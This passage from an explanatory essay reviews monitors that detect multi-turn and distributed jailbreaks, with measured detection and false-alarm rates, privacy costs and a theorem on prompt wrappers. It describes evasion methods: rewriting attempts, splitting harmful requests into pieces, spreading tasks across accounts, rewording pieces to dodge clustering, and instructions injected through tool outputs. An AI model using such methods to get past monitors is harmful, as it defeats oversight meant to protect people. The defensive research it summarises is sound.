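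Reviewers also tend to trust colleagues who have already approved something. Suppose the clerk wrongly lets 2 percent of attempts through, and her colleague approves half of what she sends without reading it and checks the rest as carefully as she does. About 1 percent of attempts then get past both, compared with 0.04 percent if the colleague always checks. Over fifty attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is about 40 percent instead of 2 percent.

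Some rules work even if the clerk has come to like and believe the caller, such as Mitnick and Simon's advice to call back on a number the office already has. The clerk can also blame the rule instead of accusing the caller of lying. But the rule delays real colleagues who need something urgently, which gives staff under pressure a reason to make exceptions for people they know.

Limiting the number of attempts works against persistence. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, allowing five attempts instead of fifty lowers the attacker's overall chance from 64 to 10 percent. He can get around a limit per caller by using another name, or a limit per clerk by ringing someone else. Counting failed attempts on each customer's record helps protect a particular record. But an attacker who would accept any record can try four times on each of a hundred and almost certainly get one, so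 the office also needs an overall count. The limit per record lets anyone lock a customer's record on purpose to annoy her.

A chat service can count repeated attempts in a similar way. Corll's detector compares consecutive user messages by the three-word sequences they share. If three pairs in a row overlap by more than half, it adds 0.7 to the score, which is enough to trigger a block. It ignores short messages because they are often similar even in harmless conversations. An attacker who thoroughly rewrites each attempt would avoid this check, so counting refusals would be harder to evade than counting similar wordings.

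### Monitors that follow one conversation

Several monitors published in 2026 keep evidence from earlier turns, but differ in what they keep. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes one that keeps a running numerical summary. A small language model turns each user message into a list of numbers that represents its apparent intent. A second network, which learned from about 437,000 conversations what to keep and what to drop, uses this list to update the summary. A classifier then judges the summary together with the latest message, so that the summary doesn't keep it from detecting a blunt attack.

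In a test on 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations, DeepContext caught 83 percent of the attacks, after 4.24 turns on average. Attacks made up 86 percent of the conversations it flagged, which works out to false alarms on about 3.5 percent of the harmless ones. None of the nine other filters in the test caught more than 61 percent of the attacks.

Albrethsen and colleagues work for Highflame, the company behind DeepContext, and they built the test themselves. Some of the test conversations came from the same collections as the training data, though the conversations themselves were different. The attacks had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations had a median of four, so a monitor that had only learned to flag long conversations would have done fairly well.

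Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, show how misleading such a difference can be. In one public collection, every gradual attack has three user turns and every comparison conversation has one, so counting turns separates the two groups perfectly. They therefore wrote a new test in which every conversation has eight turns and each attack has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic.

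They use the term "conversational risk accumulation" for danger that builds up over a conversation, and measure it with three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its opening subject, how many sensitive details the model has disclosed, and whether its refusals are becoming rarer. A simple weighted sum of the three did little better than chance on the new test, with an AUC of 0.598.

The weighted sum did far worse when Mishra and colleagues compared human-written attacks with ordinary chats of the same length. The AUC was 0.083, so the harmless chat scored higher than the attack about 92 percent of the time. Ordinary users move between subjects, as when someone planning a holiday goes from flights to visas to vaccinations, whereas an attacker may stay close to one subject. A conversation that deepens or wanders is therefore evidence of an attack only if attackers' conversations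 do so more often than other people's.

A small network trained on the same signals did much better, with an AUC of 0.919 on the attacks written by people. But at the threshold Mishra and colleagues had set using their artificial conversations, it caught only 20.7 percent of these attacks and flagged 1.8 percent of the harmless chats. A threshold that caught 90 percent of the attacks would have flagged 16.2 percent of the harmless chats.

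The network also had trouble with some kinds of attack it hadn't seen in training. Mishra and colleagues trained it on four kinds at a time and tested it on the fifth. The AUC was 1.0 when the fifth kind was an attack that wears down the model's refusals, but 0.339 when it was a harmful request split into pieces, which means the network tended to rank harmless conversations as more dangerous than the attacks. Wearing down a model leaves a visible trace because its refusals become rarer. A well-split request may never produce a refusal, so the combined harm of its pieces is harder to recognise from the general course of the conversation.

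A monitor may not need special signals in place of the full text. Albrethsen and colleagues gave four language models, three of them built as safety filters, either the whole conversation or only its last five turns, and none did better with the whole conversation. Llama Guard 4 did clearly worse, perhaps because the harmless messages interfered with detection. Qwen3Guard was also among the four. But when Mishra and colleagues tested a smaller version of it on full transcripts, it reached an AUC of 0.997 on the attacks written by people, well above that of their own network. Llama Guard 3 reached 0.695 on the same conversations. Reading the whole conversation seems to help some models with some attacks, so a developer would have to test a particular filter on realistic traffic.

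A monitor can also read the whole conversation but pass on only selected facts. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines 15 facts that can be true of a turn, such as that the user states a harmful aim, that the user continues an earlier one, that the reply gives procedural detail, or that the reply effectively refuses. Ten fixed rules describe forbidden combinations of these facts. Four rules apply within a single turn, and six link one turn to the next. Those six have the form **F**(*H* ∧ **X***G*), which means that *H* is true of some turn and *G* is true of the next.

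Every rule requires the model to have supplied something of substance, so a user who asks alarming questions but gets only refusals doesn't set off an alarm. SpecGuard can check a reply before releasing it. Each alarm lists the rule, turns and passages responsible, so a reviewer has a specific claim to confirm or reject.

On three sets of conversations, SpecGuard caught 90.7 to 98.4 percent of attacks and flagged 2.8 to 10.7 percent of harmless conversations. On the English set with the most false alarms, the rules that link turns caught 172 more attacks and added only 14 false alarms.

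SpecGuard's rules are fixed, so it can use the conversation history without friendly talk making it more lenient. Its weakness is that somebody must have foreseen the pattern, and the program must recognise the facts in whatever words the attacker uses. The three test sets contain finished conversations, so they don't show how it would perform against an attacker who adapts to its rules.

Developers can also tell the answering model to consider the whole sequence. This is easy to do and could help when a task is split into harmless-looking parts within one conversation, since the model may already have all the information and only need an instruction to combine it. It is less promising when the conversation has shifted the model's judgement, because the same model has to apply the instruction. When Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o to disregard its own essay, the essay still affected its ratings.

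### Catching an attack at the right time

A monitor that detects an attack only after an agent has sent the stolen data is of little use. Pramod and colleagues therefore measured both whether and when monitors raise the alarm. They tested 17 monitor set-ups on their benchmark of about 6,200 records of agents at work. Some records contain split tasks. In others, a harmful instruction reaches the agent through a tool, for example in an email it reads.

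For each attack they marked a "harm window", which starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, decides to send it at message 25, and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 25 or 68 counts as well timed, but one at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

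Most of the monitors caught 78 to 96 percent of the split tasks while flagging at most 10 percent of the harmless records. But their first alarm fell within the harm window only 14 to 50 percent of the time, and nearly all the badly timed alarms were too early. The best-timed monitor used one model to pick out quotations from the record and another to score only those quotations. This adds some evidence that a judge can do better with selected parts of the history than with all of it.

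An early alarm is not necessarily a failure, because an alarm before the window still prevents the harm, and the limit on false alarms means that the monitor wasn't just flagging everyone. Pramod and colleagues object that such an alarm disrupts the agent's work before the agent has done anything wrong. They read 21 early alarms and found that most concerned preparatory steps, and that in one case nothing harmful had happened. Whether an early alarm is acceptable probably depends on the response to it, since it could justify closer monitoring long before it justified stopping the work.

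The boundaries of the window are also somewhat uncertain. Language models labelled where the harm began in the split tasks, and when two models labelled the same 40 records, they chose the same message only 67.5 percent of the time. When Pramod and colleagues also accepted alarms up to four messages before the window, the share of well-timed alarms rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they examined this way.

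A monitor's accuracy depends as much on what it judges as on how much it reads. A monitor that read the full record and judged the intent of the tasks had an AUC of 0.96 on split tasks, but only 0.52 when the harmful instruction came through a tool. Another monitor that read the same record but judged the agent's current action had AUCs of 0.95 and 0.99 respectively, because the agent has to act before any harm occurs, whoever gave the instruction.

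Pramod and colleagues also created versions of the attacks in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most models, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these refusals. The benchmark counts these alarms as false because no harm followed. They might still be useful to a defender trying to stop repeated attempts, who needs to count the refused ones, though it can be a mistake to block a user because of one.

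### Comparing conversations across accounts

If an attacker spreads the pieces of a task over several accounts, no single conversation contains the whole attack. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind and a monitor built to detect it. A weaker model received a complete hacking exercise and handed out narrow, ordinary-looking pieces of it to copies of GPT-5.2, each in a separate conversation. The weaker model solved none of the exercises alone, but between 36.7 and 40.0 percent of them with this help. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught this attack only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

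Brown and colleagues built a monitor that sorts requests into groups by similarity, regardless of who sent them. It compares each new request only with a summary of each group, because rereading every user's history each time a message arrives would be impractical. An ordinary monitor first gives the request a suspicion score. The system keeps the most suspicious entries in each group, without duplicates, and adds up their scores. If the total is high enough, a language model reads the entries together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. A single request can also trigger this review if it is suspicious enough. About 99 percent of requests pass through with almost no added delay.

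This is much like searching the insurer's log by subject. The attacker can use a different name for each request, but the requests still have to serve one goal, so they tend to resemble one another.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor with 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation. At a setting that flagged 4.30 percent of the harmless conversations, it caught 85.0 percent of the campaigns. The standard monitor caught 68.3 percent at the comparison setting, and reached 85.0 percent only when it flagged 9.01 percent of the harmless conversations. At a stricter setting, with 1.47 percent of harmless conversations flagged, the new monitor caught 65.8 percent of the campaigns and the standard one caught 55 percent.

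The new monitor's advantage was therefore moderate, and it shrinks as harmless traffic grows, because a group is then more likely to fill up with innocent requests that look slightly suspicious. This matters on a large service, where attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found they could delay detection by describing related pieces of work in different terms, so that the pieces fell into different groups. Brown and colleagues responded by comparing each request with several nearby groups. They acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete parts of a task.

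The monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks. The testers reused variations of the same attack under different user names, and the monitor flagged them more often as they accumulated. Comparing accounts therefore makes it harder for an attacker to start afresh after a refusal, much as a clerk's warning to her colleagues hinders a suspicious caller.

### What the alarms cost

Detection rates are a poor guide to how many innocent people a monitor would affect. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and a monitor catches 85 percent of attacks and flags 4.3 percent of harmless conversations. For every 10,000 conversations, it flags about 430 harmless ones and catches 0.85 attacks on average, which is just over 500 false alarms for each attack caught. The table shows the same calculation for the other monitors.

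| Monitor and test | Attacks caught (%) | Harmless conversations flagged (%) | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corll's formula, assembled attacks | 90.8 | 1.2 | 130 |
| SpecGuard, Chinese conversations | 98.4 | 2.8 | 280 |
| DeepContext | 83 | about 3.5 | 420 |
| Cross-account monitor | 85.0 | 4.3 | 510 |
| SpecGuard, English conversations with most false alarms | 96.9 | 10.7 | 1,100 |
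| Network by Mishra and colleagues, attacks written by people | 90 | 16.2 | 1,800 |

The table doesn't show which monitor is best, because each was tested on different attacks and harmless conversations. Corll's formula has the fewest false alarms but misses gradual escalation entirely. The figure for the cross-account monitor is probably too low, because Brown and colleagues counted detections per campaign but false alarms per conversation. If a campaign has five conversations, and one conversation in 10,000 still belongs to an attack, the monitor raises about 2,500 false alarms for each campaign it catches.

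If a person spent five minutes on each of 500 alarms, finding one attack would take more than forty hours. A second automatic check could reduce the work. If it cleared 95 percent of the false alarms and kept 90 percent of the real attacks, about 28 false alarms would remain for each attack caught. This assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first, which is doubtful if both read the same conversation.

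When an alarm is raised, a service could respond mildly to weak evidence and more firmly as evidence accumulates, as the insurer might ask for identification long before it reported a caller to the police. An honest user can explain in a few seconds what the information is for, but she may lose weeks of work if the service closes her account. Even a mild response can alert an attacker, though. If the service asks about his purpose, he may realise that he has aroused suspicion and move to another account.

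Monitoring whole conversations also reduces privacy for everyone. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a form of surveillance and warn that high detection scores alone don't make it ready to control real traffic. To compare accounts, a service must keep evidence about people who have done nothing wrong and examine it alongside evidence about strangers. Deleting the evidence after a month would limit the intrusion, but a patient attacker could wait that long, and the XZ campaign lasted more than two years.

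A service could store less by keeping only scores or a numerical summary. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that this could replace large archives of text. However, a user can't easily dispute an alarm based on DeepContext's summary, which is a list of 2,048 numbers. SpecGuard's alarms are easier to dispute because they include the passages that caused them, but the service then has to keep those passages.

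### What the impossibility theorem covers

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Defense Trilemma* that, under certain conditions, a wrapper, which is a program that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it, can't make every prompt safe. The proof assumes that the wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged and is continuous, meaning that small changes to a prompt cause only small changes to the rewritten version. It also assumes that prompts vary in danger without sudden jumps, that some are safe and some unsafe, and that the space of possible prompts is connected, or all in one piece.

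To see why, suppose each prompt is a number from 0 to 1 that also measures its danger, and everything below 0.5 is safe. The wrapper must leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 isn't below the threshold.

This failure is small, since the prompt lies exactly on the boundary and a defender could set the threshold a little lower. Bhatt and colleagues prove the stronger result that a whole region of prompts remains unsafe after rewriting when danger rises steeply near the boundary compared with how much the wrapper can reduce it. Whether this applies to a real model depends on how its risk varies between similar prompts, which has to be measured.

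Text doesn't vary continuously, so they also prove a version for a finite set of prompts, in which a wrapper that makes every prompt safe must turn some different prompts into the same one. The wrapper leaves safe prompts as they are, so any unsafe prompt it makes safe must end up identical to one of them. This is not necessarily a problem, since a filter that replaces every harmful request with the same harmless sentence does it deliberately.

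The theorem doesn't apply to most of the defences in this section. Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude classifiers that reject inputs, filters on the model's output, human review and safety training. A monitor that blocks a conversation doesn't rewrite it, and the change from allowing to blocking isn't continuous. The theorem also doesn't cover a clerk who refuses a caller or asks a colleague to decide.

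Monitors have a different limit, which follows from the calculation with twelve questions. If honest people and attackers are equally likely to send a particular sequence of requests, its likelihood ratio is 1, so seeing it doesn't change the odds that the sender is an attacker, however long the sequence is. To learn more, a defender then needs information from outside the sequence, such as who the sender is or what he does with the answers.
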